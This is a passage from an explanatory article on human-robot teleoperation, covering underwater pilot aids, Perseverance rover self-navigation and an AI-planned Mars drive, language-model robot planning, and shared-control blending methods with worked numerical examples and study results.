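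Despite this advantage, the models made nine of the ten objects too small, by 11 to 38% on average. A pilot steering by such a model would expect more room around an obstacle than there is. The arm was also bolted down, and sensors in its joints measured exactly where the camera was. A vehicle drifting in a current could not locate its camera that exactly. No pilots took part, but Phung hopes to show them such maps in virtual-reality headsets in real time, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI).

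### What helps the pilot

Several recent experiments tested displays on people. *EgoExo++* (Abdullah, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addressed the soda-straw problem by giving the pilot a view from outside the vehicle. The software tracks the vehicle's position and draws a model of the vehicle into pictures its camera took earlier, as if a second camera were following behind. A newer version adds a reconstructed seabed, so the pilot can also look down from above.

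Fifteen people, eight of them novices, followed pipelines through a simulated underwater plant. With the outside view, they finished about 16% faster than with the ordinary camera, had two collisions instead of five, and rated the mental demand at 6.1 out of 20 instead of 9.3. Everyone in the main experiment used the ordinary camera first, so practice may explain some of the gain, although the results were similar when the researchers reversed the order for some participants. The outside view depends on visual tracking, which often fails in noisy pictures with few landmarks. In murky water, where pilots need the outside view most, it may therefore show the vehicle in the wrong place.

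Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation*, found that an outside view made people faster only when there was a delay in the control loop. Thirty people steered through a simulated flooded facility full of pipes, using the ordinary camera alone, the camera with a vest that vibrated near obstacles, or an outside view. Without a delay, people took about 102 to 103 seconds on average with all three. The vest kept them closer to the middle of the passage, and measurements of brain activity showed no difference in workload. With a one-second delay, people using the outside view finished in 110 seconds instead of 118 and spent less than half as much time in collision.

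Results with headsets are mixed. Sasago, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026), in *MR-GLi*, had 20 people grip and move a hard block and a sponge with an underwater arm. A close-up video and a gauge of the gripping force appeared either on a monitor or in a headset, where they floated next to the gripper. People kept the force within the target range 86% of the time with both displays. Moving an object took 14.1 seconds with the headset and 16.7 with the monitor, and median workload was 42 out of 100 with the headset and 50 with the monitor. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in time came close and may partly come from practice. The headset made it much easier to look back and forth between the work and the gauge. The operators sat about three metres from the tank and could see into it, so the experiment is weak evidence about pilots who have only a camera.

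More seriously, a headset that replaces the pilot's whole view can disorient the pilot. In *SubSense*, Chen, Blow and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to move stacked discs between poles in a tank, once with an ordinary display and once with a virtual-reality headset and a glove. The glove controlled the robot's gripper, and a motor at the wrist vibrated when the gripper had hold of a disc. With the headset and glove, collisions fell sharply, and so did the number of times somebody had to reach in and help. But several participants stopped early because they felt disoriented, and the display began to lag after about ten minutes, while undersea jobs often last for hours.

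A pilot can also learn about a current through touch. In *Cognitive and Behavioural Effects of Haptic Feedback for ROV Teleoperation* (Brown, Farkhatdinov and Jenkin, 2026), eight novices drove a real vehicle four metres across an indoor pool to a red buoy. In some runs, a thruster created a cross-current that the camera did not show. A touchpad vibrated to indicate the current and its direction, and its softness changed with the distance to the buoy.

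The current cut the average speed from 0.36 to 0.29 metres per second, and the touch signals raised it to 0.39. At those speeds, covering the four metres in the current takes about 14 seconds without the signals and 10 with them. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that the signals made novices' positioning 28% more accurate. After practice, people strayed about 30% less from the direct path.

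The effect on workload is less clear. Brown and colleagues measured it with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which higher scores mean a heavier load. The average was 24.8 in still water, 32.1 in the current and 31.3 in the current with touch signals. Frustration was highest with the touchpad. In the first round, the workload score in the current was 38.7 without the signals and 29.3 with them. In the second, when people knew the task, it was 25.4 without them and 33.0 with them. With only eight people, this could be chance, or the touchpad may help beginners and distract them later.

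Sound may serve the same purpose. *Comparative assessment of human machine interfaces* found that pilots followed visual guidance better than sound guidance when they had nothing else to look at, but that sound worked better when they had a second visual task.

None of these experiments varied how murky the water was. Brown and colleagues expect touch to help more when the picture fails, which is plausible, but their participants could see the buoy. Most of the volunteers were not professional pilots, and professionals may already have learned to notice a current from small movements in the picture. The evidence supports outside views and touch signals as aids in clear water, but doesn't show whether they help in a silt cloud.

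### The robot looks through the same water

Murky water can hamper autonomous robots as well as human pilots, because many robots also navigate by camera. Their software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a brick, and calculates the robot's movement from how these points shift between pictures. In very turbid water, the images are at times too blurred for the software to find any points, according to *Opti-Acoustic Scene Reconstruction in Highly Turbid Underwater Environments* (2025). A robot that depends on them then loses track of its own position as well as its target. Drifting particles can also mislead the software, because they look like points on a fixed object.

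Xu and colleagues conclude instead that human remote control remains mandatory in cluttered underwater structures because autonomous navigation fails too easily there. The pilot and the program work from the same murky picture, so poor visibility supports this conclusion only if people make better use of that picture. They probably do when recognising a half-buried valve from a glimpse of its handle. Sonar measures the distance to a wall better than either a person or a program can from video.

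*SonarSweep* compared sonar and camera on pictures from a test tank that the researchers had made artificially murkier. The sonar-only method's error in estimating distance stayed the same at every level of murkiness. Combining sonar and camera was more accurate than using either alone, even in the murkiest condition. A robot can use these distance estimates directly, but a pilot needs a display that makes them understandable.

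In poor visibility, the choice between human and robot control also depends on the task. Autonomous vehicles already map the seabed in total darkness, because a survey from a steady height involves measuring distances, with little need to recognize objects. But to cut a rope away from a valve, the pilot or robot has to tell the rope from the hose beside it. In thick silt, either may have to back off and wait for it to settle.

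## How does a robot carry out a high-level command?

An operator who can't steer well through a delayed or unclear picture can give the robot a goal instead. The robot then has to perceive its surroundings and control its own movements, usually in layers. Each layer breaks an instruction from above into smaller ones for the layer below, then reports whether they worked.

### From the order to the motors

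Suppose the operator types "pick up the mug". The top layer turns the words into a condition that a program can test, such as "the mug is in the gripper and clear of the table". Clicking on the mug in the camera picture would leave less to interpret. Either way, the robot locates the mug by matching the word or click to a patch of the picture and measuring the distance to that patch with a depth sensor or a second camera.

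A task planner splits the job into steps: drive to the table, reach for the mug's handle, close the gripper, and lift. For each step, a path planner searches for a route that keeps the arm clear of the jug beside the mug. At the lowest level, motor controllers compare each joint's angle with the planned angle, often hundreds of times a second, and correct the difference.

When the movement ends, the robot checks the condition from the top layer. If the camera still shows a mug on the table, the robot can try another grip. After a few failures it should stop and tell the operator, because more attempts won't help if it has mistaken a bowl for the mug.

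The operator acts only at the top level of control, and all the fast loops run inside the robot. If the mug starts to slip, the gripper can tighten within hundredths of a second, however far away the operator is. With a 3.5-second delay, picking up the mug takes about 9 seconds with one command and one check at the end, compared with about 49 seconds by move-and-wait. But every problem the robot cannot solve alone adds another round trip.

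### What people on Earth specify

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in 2021, depends heavily on high-level commands because a signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built and runs the rover. JPL engineers study pictures of the ground and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They can also mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

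Rover planners, the engineers who plan the drives, also choose how much freedom the rover has on each stretch. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings. In standard mode, the rover steers around any obstacle it detects. In guarded mode, it stops when an obstacle blocks the path. In unguarded mode, it follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its own image processing finds.

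### How the rover chooses a path

In standard mode the rover drives in steps of about a metre. At the start of each step, two cameras on its mast take a picture at the same moment. A rock appears in a slightly different place in each picture, and the size of this shift gives its distance:

*Z* = *fB*/*d*,

where *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift in pixels. The cameras are about 42 cm apart, and their focal length is roughly 590 pixels at the resolution that the navigation software uses. A rock 5 metres away therefore shifts by about 50 pixels, and one 15 metres away by about 17. An error of half a pixel misplaces the near rock by 5 cm and the far one by almost half a metre. The software looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead.

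Each pair of pictures gives about 200,000 measurements, according to Farkas (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*. Sojourner, the first Mars rover, used 20 in 1997. The software uses the measurements to build an elevation map, which stores the height of the ground around the rover. Because the wheels slip on sand, the software also compares successive pictures to work out how far the rover has moved. The rover needs this method, called visual odometry, to line up new measurements with the old map.

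The software then ranks a list of possible paths. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, a full safety check takes a lot of computing, so the software checks the most promising paths first and goes further down the list only if they all fail. The rover's main processor runs at only 133 megahertz, and housekeeping tasks take up about half of its time.

*Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software checks a path. It draws a box around each wheel's planned position and finds the highest and lowest ground inside. Those heights limit how far the rover could tilt and how low its belly could hang. Suppose the belly is 60 cm above the wheels' points of contact, and the wheels could sink 10 cm below the ground around a rock. The belly could then be as low as 50 cm above that ground, so the software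 rejects a path over a 55 cm rock, even though the wheels might land on higher ground. The boxes grow with distance and expected slip. The check rejects some safe paths, but a path that passes is safe if the map and the slip estimate are right.

Earlier rovers used a cruder check that treated the whole vehicle as a disc. They needed a gap wide enough for the rover to face in any direction and could not plan to straddle a rock. McHenry and colleagues found that this method had almost no chance of finding a 100-metre path where rocks covered 15% of the ground.

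Perseverance does these calculations while it moves. During one step, it plans the next from the position it expects to reach, using a map whose newest pictures date from the start of the step before. Just before taking the new step, it repeats the check with a better estimate of its position. If no path passes, the drive ends and people on Earth look for a way forward.

On 10 December 2025 the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. If people had approved each metre separately, they would have spent almost a week waiting for signals, which took about 40 minutes to make the round trip.

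### How much of the driving is its own?

Self-driving used to make rovers much slower. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, drives towards a waypoint at about 103 metres an hour without visual odometry or hazard avoidance, and at 11 with both, because it has to stop and process its pictures. Its operators rarely used the two together. Perseverance has an extra processor for images, and self-driving no longer slows it much. By December 2025 it had averaged 93 metres an hour in standard mode, when it drives itself, and 82 in unguarded mode. The planners may use unguarded mode for more awkward ground, so these averages don't prove that self-driving is faster.

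Verma, Maimone and colleagues reported in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) that the navigation software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. The comparable figure for the Opportunity rover was 2.4 km in 14 years, about 5% of its total distance. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) estimates that Perseverance crossed one boulder field in about a third of the time earlier NASA rovers would have needed. NASA (2026) announced that Perseverance broke Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026. Farkas gives the new total as 45.22 km and the self-driven share as more than 90%.

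That share probably overstates how often the rover chooses its own path. Maimone and colleagues also report over 90% for the 42.3 km driven up to December 2025, but their breakdown by mode attributes only 75% of the distance to standard mode and 23% to unguarded mode. The rover can map and assess the ground while it follows a path sent from Earth, and the higher figure seems to include those stretches. If so, the rover assessed the ground along about nine-tenths of its route and chose its own path along three-quarters of it, almost always between waypoints that people had set.

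The percentage is also a poor measure of how much human work the rover needs. The JPL team that looks after its driving, arm and sampling equipment has had up to 60 engineers.

### Where the rover needed people

Between 20 March and 24 May 2024, Perseverance could not drive itself because the ground was too rocky or tilted by more than 16 degrees. Engineers had based the 16-degree limit on a test rover's worst results in pure sand. A JPL team ran simulations, relaxed the limits and updated the software, and the rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees by itself.

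That autumn the planners chose a route up a hill that looked easy and resembled ground Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. The soil gave the wheels little grip, and many drives stopped early. The planners noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, guessed that the ground there was less slippery, and got the rover across by driving it sideways to the slope and backwards. The planners had misjudged the soil too, but they could find another way up from a clue that the rover's software was not built to use.

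Ground with few distinctive points caused a different problem, because visual odometry relies on them, as the camera-guided underwater robots do. One 75-metre stretch had so few that it accounted for 42% of the method's failures in the whole mission, and two drives stopped there. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required visual odometry to work only once every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without progress, and earlier drives had shown that the ground was firm. After 26 metres the view improved and visual odometry worked again.

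The rover can now also find its position without help from its operators. Small errors in visual odometry add up, so people on Earth used to tell the rover where it was, at most once a day, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). On 2 February 2026, the rover located itself after a 159-metre drive by converting five pairs of pictures into a view from above and matching this view to an orbital map in its memory.

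Some of the memory chip's cells are faulty, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 cm. The first run failed and the next two gave identical results. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives of a kilometre or more from a single plan.

### Waypoints from an AI model

In December 2025 JPL also tried having an AI model choose the waypoints. It used Anthropic's Claude, which can analyse images as well as text. Claude received orbital images and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

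The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route against ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen. The pictures showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

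JPL announced that the AI had created the route "without the input of human route planners". That describes Claude's draft, but human drivers adjusted the plan before it went to Mars. JPL also states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account that Claude lacked the ground-level pictures. The discrepancy matters because the only correction Anthropic describes was based on those pictures.

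The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm this, and neither organisation compares the route with one a person planned over the same ground. Anthropic also has a product to promote. The experiment does show that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route, though the rover's own navigation still guided it between the waypoints. NASA has published an animation of the second drive showing the paths the rover evaluated. Planners use such animations to understand why the rover took one path over the others.

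### From written scripts to learned movements

The Perseverance rover receives its commands as code, which leaves little ambiguity about terms such as "waypoint", but people at home give robots commands in ordinary words. Programmers used to handle these commands by writing a script for each task, so a robot with a script for "bring a cup" had nothing to run when somebody asked for "something to drink from".

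SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022, used a language model to choose from skills the robot had already learned. A language model alone might respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. SayCan therefore multiplied two estimates for each skill: how suitable the language model rated it as the next step, and how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current situation. For example, "wipe the table" might score 0.6 for suitability but only 0.1 for feasibility because the robot has no sponge, while "find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

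In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% but carried out only 60%, so the new surroundings reduced its success at carrying out instructions more than its success at planning.

Vision-language-action models learn the movements as well. These neural networks take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has learned from pictures and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them teleoperated. The web training helps the network handle unfamiliar objects, because it may recognise a toy dinosaur even if no robot in the recordings picked one up. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly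 from robot recordings.

Later systems brought some of the layers back, partly because a large network is too slow to control motors directly. Helix, which the robot company Figure introduced in 2025, has a large network that interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a small one that adjusts the joints 200 times a second. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, also from 2025, first describes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

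Long tasks remain harder to judge. In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but a single filmed run gives no success rate. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge tested entries on 50 long household tasks in simulation, and the winner scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Newer models probably do better.

Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found that set-ups and measures varied widely. They describe the research as largely exploratory. They also cite a survey of 250 papers, which found that language models improve robots' knowledge and reasoning but add bias and privacy risks and require more computing power.

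Long tasks are difficult partly because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot never notices a failure, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it can try each step once more after noticing a failure, it completes the task 95% of the time when it notices every failure and 59% when it notices only half. Better checking can therefore make a robot much more likely to finish a long task, even if its movements do not improve.

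### How commands go wrong, and what catches the errors

Some errors come from ambiguous commands. If there are two mugs on the table, "pick up the mug" does not specify which one the operator wants. The robot could outline the mug it has selected on the operator's screen, so the operator can catch a mistake before the arm moves. Asking "Shall I pick up the mug?" would not help, because the operator would answer yes whichever mug the robot had selected. The preview adds one signal round trip between robot and operator, which takes negligible time in a kitchen but up to 44 minutes when the robot is on Mars.

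A clear order can still lead to a plan that the robot cannot execute. The mug may be out of reach, or the jug may block the only way to the handle. Simulation can reveal such problems, and a display can show the operator a virtual copy of the arm making the movement before the real arm moves. But a simulation can miss problems if its model of the world is wrong. One that assumed ordinary soil would not have predicted the trouble Perseverance had on a slippery hill.

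Operators sometimes go ahead despite a known risk. In March 2025 JPL's operators noticed that a rock was more uneven than the guidelines for the rover's drill allowed, but the team accepted the risk because the scientists were keen to study it. The drill's stabilisers slipped early on, and the attempt failed.

A robot may also register a step as complete when it isn't. If the gripper closes on air and the program checks only that the fingers have closed, the robot will carry nothing to the sink and report success. The check needs independent evidence, such as the force on the fingers or a new picture of the table. Visual odometry does this for the rover's wheels, by revealing slip:

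slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels rolled).

On one sandy slope, wheel slip exceeded 94%, so a metre of wheel rotation moved the rover less than 6 cm. A rover that counted only wheel turns would have recorded the whole metre.

Checks can also stop a robot when nothing is wrong. In December 2021 Perseverance's arm halted while leaving its storage position because a sideways force was 1 newton over the limit. Engineers raised the limit, but after similar stops in 2024 they worked out how the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature and designed separate limits for that movement. In July 2025 a small rock slowly shifted beneath the drill until a force limit stopped the arm, but the drill had already gone deep enough for scientists to study the rock. When a slip halts drilling, recovery often takes a Martian day or more, so engineers have good reason to avoid overly strict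 limits.

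## How can a person and a robot share the controls at the same moment?

Under shared control, the operator keeps steering while software adjusts the movement. With a high-level command, by contrast, the operator hands over a whole step and checks the result. Shared control helps when the operator can see what to do but has only crude controls. For example, a typical joystick moves in two or three directions, while a gripper can move in three directions and rotate about three axes.

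Many times a second, the software infers what the operator is reaching for, computes how the robot would move there by itself, and combines that movement with the operator's.

### Two cups on a table

The usual way to combine the two movements is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat it as a common description of many earlier methods:

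*u* = (1 − *a*)*u*ₚ + *a* *u*ᵣ.

Here *u*ₚ is the person's command, *u*ᵣ is the robot's, and *a* is the robot's share, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot steers alone). The share rises as the robot becomes more confident that it has inferred the right goal. In an earlier version of the work, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a simple measure of confidence, 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the inferred goal and *D* is a distance beyond which confidence is zero.

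For example, a table might have a red cup on the left and a blue cup 60 cm to its right. The gripper is between them, 20 cm from the blue cup. The robot assumes the nearest cup is the goal. If *D* is 50 cm and *a* equals the confidence, *a* is 0.6.

An operator reaching for the blue cup uses the joystick to move the gripper right at 10 cm per second, but accidentally adds a forward drift of 2 cm per second. The robot's command is 10 cm per second to the right, with no drift. The blend gives the operator's command a weight of 0.4, so the gripper still moves right at 10 cm per second but drifts forward at only 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 cm per second. Over the two seconds it takes to reach the cup, the gripper strays by 1.6 cm instead of 4 cm, which could determine whether it closes around the cup or knocks it over.

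If the operator wants the red cup, the same rule does harm. The operator pushes left at 10 cm per second and the robot pulls right just as fast:

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10 = +2.

The gripper moves towards the blue cup at 2 cm per second, even though the operator is pushing fully against it. The robot's confidence grows as the gripper gets closer. At 10 cm from the blue cup, *a* is 0.8 and the gripper moves the wrong way at 6 cm per second.

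Limiting the robot's share prevents this. With *a* capped at 0.4, the gripper moves left slowly, at 2 cm per second. After five seconds it passes the midpoint, and the robot switches to the red cup and starts to help.

A better remedy is to infer the goal from the whole path. Suppose the gripper started 10 cm from the blue cup and has moved left to its present position. Going on to the blue cup would make the whole trip 30 cm instead of 10, a detour of 20 cm. Going on to the red cup would involve no detour. If the probability of a goal falls by a factor of *e* for every 10 cm of detour, the probability for the red cup is 88%, even though the blue cup is nearer.

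Dragan and Srinivasa tested both rules on eight students who steered a robot arm by moving their own arms. The students always had to grasp the farther of two objects. The rule that used the path picked the right object a significantly larger share of the time. This rule has trouble when one object is behind the other, because the way to the far one leads past the near one.

The students also tried a timid mode, which limited the robot's share of control, and an aggressive mode, in which the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive mode was faster for every student when the robot had the right goal and the object was hard to reach, but the timid mode was better when the robot had the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases, though this figure is rough because so few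 people took part.

A robot can also be confident in the wrong goal because it compares the possible goals only with each other. Suppose the operator is reaching for a spoon that isn't on the robot's list of goals. If the movement so far implies a detour of 30 cm for the red cup and 60 cm for the blue one, the robot gives the red cup a probability of 95%, although that goal explains the movement badly. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore bases the robot's share of control on a separate estimate of confidence in the most likely goal, not on that goal's probability relative to the others.

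### Guides the operator can feel

Some kinds of help need much less guessing. In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, Rosenberg (1992) introduced virtual fixtures, which are guides that exist only in software, by comparing them to a ruler. A ruler blocks only the pencil's sideways movement and leaves the drawing to the person. Similarly, a virtual fixture can hold a tool to a line or keep it out of a forbidden region, such as the space around an artery.

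To keep a tool on a line, the software splits the operator's movement into a part along the line and a part across it. It passes on the movement along the line in full and reduces the sideways movement. If a fixture lets through a tenth of the sideways movement, a drift of 2 cm per second shrinks to 0.2 cm per second. This again blends the operator's command with the robot's, which here is the operator's movement without the sideways part.

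Rosenberg (1993), in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments*, tested combinations of touch and sound in a standard remote-handling task. According to VR & AR Wiki's *Virtual fixture*, eight people put pegs into holes, and performance improved by up to roughly 70%.

Many fixtures push back through the control handle, which is called haptic shared control. In the simplest version, the handle behaves as if a spring tied it to the line. If the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, an operator who strays 3 cm feels a push of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, and can overcome it by pushing harder. With an ordinary blend, the joystick moves freely, and the operator can see the robot's correction only on the screen.

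These forces also avoid the growing swings that delayed force feedback can cause, because the operator's station can calculate them from a stored model, with no signal delay. In a pilot test of cutting a thermal blanket like those that cover spacecraft, fixtures shortened the work and prevented serious errors such as tears. They helped most with a simulated delay of four seconds. But if the blanket has moved since the model was made, the fixture is in the wrong place.

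The best rule for setting the guiding force depends on the surroundings. *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* (Boulay, Vulliez and Daney, 2026) compared three such rules on a vertical-farming task in six scenarios. A spring and damper worked best in clutter. A potential field, which typically attracts the tool to its goal and repels it from obstacles, worked best in open space but was risky near obstacles. A guiding tube, which leaves the tool free inside a corridor, was a compromise. The size of the guiding force was related to people's trust in the system and their comfort with it.

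Somebody also has to define the guide. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) describes software that builds one from a few points demonstrated by a person and varies its stiffness depending on how certain the path is. In a pilot with ten people, the guide improved accuracy, though in one analysis its effect on how far cuts strayed was not statistically significant. In *HARMONI* (2025), 20 people steered both a mobile robot and an arm with one handle, and force cues kept them closer to the intended path.

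Forces felt through the controls can also serve as a warning. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, had 20 people fly simulated teams of drones that had to stay in contact with each other. The control handle passed on the forces the software used to hold the team together. This feedback significantly shortened the task when people flew one drone and the others followed. When people pulled several drones by a virtual anchor point, they felt more effective with the feedback but were not significantly faster.

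### When two safe commands cause a crash

Blending two safe paths can cause a collision, even if the robot has inferred the goal correctly. Suppose a post stands between the gripper and the mug, and the gripper's centre must stay at least 10 cm from the post's centre. The operator steers along a path 15 cm to the left of it, and the robot has planned one 15 cm to the right. With equal shares, the gripper goes straight into the post. It collides for any value of *a* between about 0.17 and 0.83, so it gets past only if one of the two paths has little weight.

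In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) argues that the problem arises because the robot commits to a single best route before it considers the operator's. Under Trautman's alternative, the robot keeps several safe routes open, scores each one on its own merits and on its fit with the operator's movement, and multiplies the two scores. For example, if the operator is steering left, the right-hand route might score 0.6 on merit and 0.1 on fit, and the left-hand route 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the robot helps the operator take the left-hand route. Trautman proved that blending is not optimal in general when the operator or the robot has several plausible routes, but did no experiments.

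Another approach is to blend the person's and the robot's commands first, then correct the result. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) do this with a filter that searches for a similar movement without a collision. At each step, the arm may cover only part of the remaining distance to an obstacle. If the limit is a fifth, an arm 10 cm away can move 2 cm closer, and an arm 1 cm away can move 2 mm closer.

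Ten people used the system in virtual reality to pick three cubes out of clutter and put them in a basket. Without the collision filter, blending tended to increase collisions. The filter reduced them, but people had the fewest collisions with the filter and no blending. With so few people this is only a trend, but it suggests that in tight spaces the filter may help more than a pull towards the goal. Even with the filter, the arm averaged 17 collisions per run in a simulated shelf where the planned path deliberately cut into the frame, compared with 44 when it ignored obstacles.

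A filter that checks only one step ahead can also let the operator steer into a dead end. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a set of states from which a safe command always exists. If the robot's model of the obstacles is right, it can always avoid a collision as long as it stays inside the set.

### Steering a learned model

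All these methods need a list of goals, a path or a map of obstacles. A vision-language-action model can supply the robot's command without them. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended an operator's joystick commands with those of π0.5, one such model, without retraining it. When the joystick is idle, the model controls the robot on its own.

They compared three rules for what happens when the operator does steer. The first gives each side half. The second sets the model's share by the angle *θ* between the two commands:

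*a* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−6 cos *θ*)).

The model gets almost all the control when its command and the operator's point the same way, and the operator gets almost all of it when they point in opposite directions. An operator pulling away from the wrong cup would therefore meet hardly any resistance. The third rule is a takeover, a quick form of traded control that gives the operator full control for as long as the joystick moves.

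Fourteen people put cups on plates and objects into drawers in simulation. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The table gives the averages Zhou and colleagues reported. Workload is measured on the NASA-TLX questionnaire's scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time with human input, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
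|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Blend by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, people using any of the three rules succeeded about twice as often as with teleoperation, steered for less than half the time and found the work easier. However, takeover, which involves no blending, had the highest score, 77.4%. The equal blend was no better than teleoperation in simulation, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the model's, and opposite commands cancel out when the person and the model each have half the control.

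The size of the gain also depends on the tasks, and the model nearly always failed these ones. In a simulated kitchen where the model already completed 91% of steps alone, an expert using the blend by agreement raised the rate to 95%. In three other tasks with the real arm, an expert in the same room succeeded every time by teleoperation, so the model could only improve the speed.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the arm can still hit an obstacle under their blended commands when the model steers left and the person steers right. If one command points 45 degrees left and the other 45 degrees right, they are at right angles, so the formula gives *a* = 0.5 and the arm moves straight ahead.

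### Help that feels like interference

People may not want a robot's help, even when it works. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm to a can, with the robot's share of control set between 0 and 1. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control of it.

The researchers suggest that people compare the movement they commanded with the one they see, and feel less in control the more the two differ. In the example with the cups, the blend turns the operator's command by about 7 degrees when the robot has the right goal and by 180 degrees when it has the wrong one, although *a* is 0.6 both times. Their suggestion would explain why some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students didn't notice that the aggressive mode had taken over, since the robot was going where they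 wanted.

Users don't always prefer help that improves their performance. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots. With the real arm, the three rules shortened his tasks by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged, yet he rated all three as more work than teleoperation and liked teleoperation best. Guler and colleagues' participants were divided between those who preferred no help and those who preferred the blend with the safety filter. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) notes that a method that can help before the goal is certain improved performance, but users had mixed feelings about it compared with ordinary blending.

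People don't always feel less in control when a robot helps. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided 30 people into three groups. The two groups with help rated their overall control at 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the group without it. The robot didn't alter the person's commands, but took over one arm for a short movement and then handed it back. However, people concentrating on the task missed the on-screen messages announcing this, and some ended up fighting the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa's students said they liked help when they could see that the robot was doing the right thing.

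How much control people feel also depends on who decides what the robot does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people felt largely in control of an autonomous household robot if they had programmed it themselves, and less so if a third party was involved. For risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred robots that gave them more control.

One option is to let users set the robot's share of control. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for this, but in two-thirds of trials nobody turned it during the task, and the average setting was usually close to the starting value of 0.5. People may have been content with that setting, or too busy steering to adjust it. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a system that automatically sets the share separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so an operator can correct the gripper's height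 while the robot keeps it level. The operator gains control by pushing harder or by giving commands that differ from the robot's, and the share changes gradually to give the operator time to react.

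## On the same task, which does better: the person, the robot or the two together?

Zhou and colleagues' learned model nearly always failed on its own, so almost any human help improved the result. On other tasks, the robot does best without human control. Which of the three does best can change within one experiment, when the light gets worse or the target gets smaller.

### Drilling holes and fixing brackets

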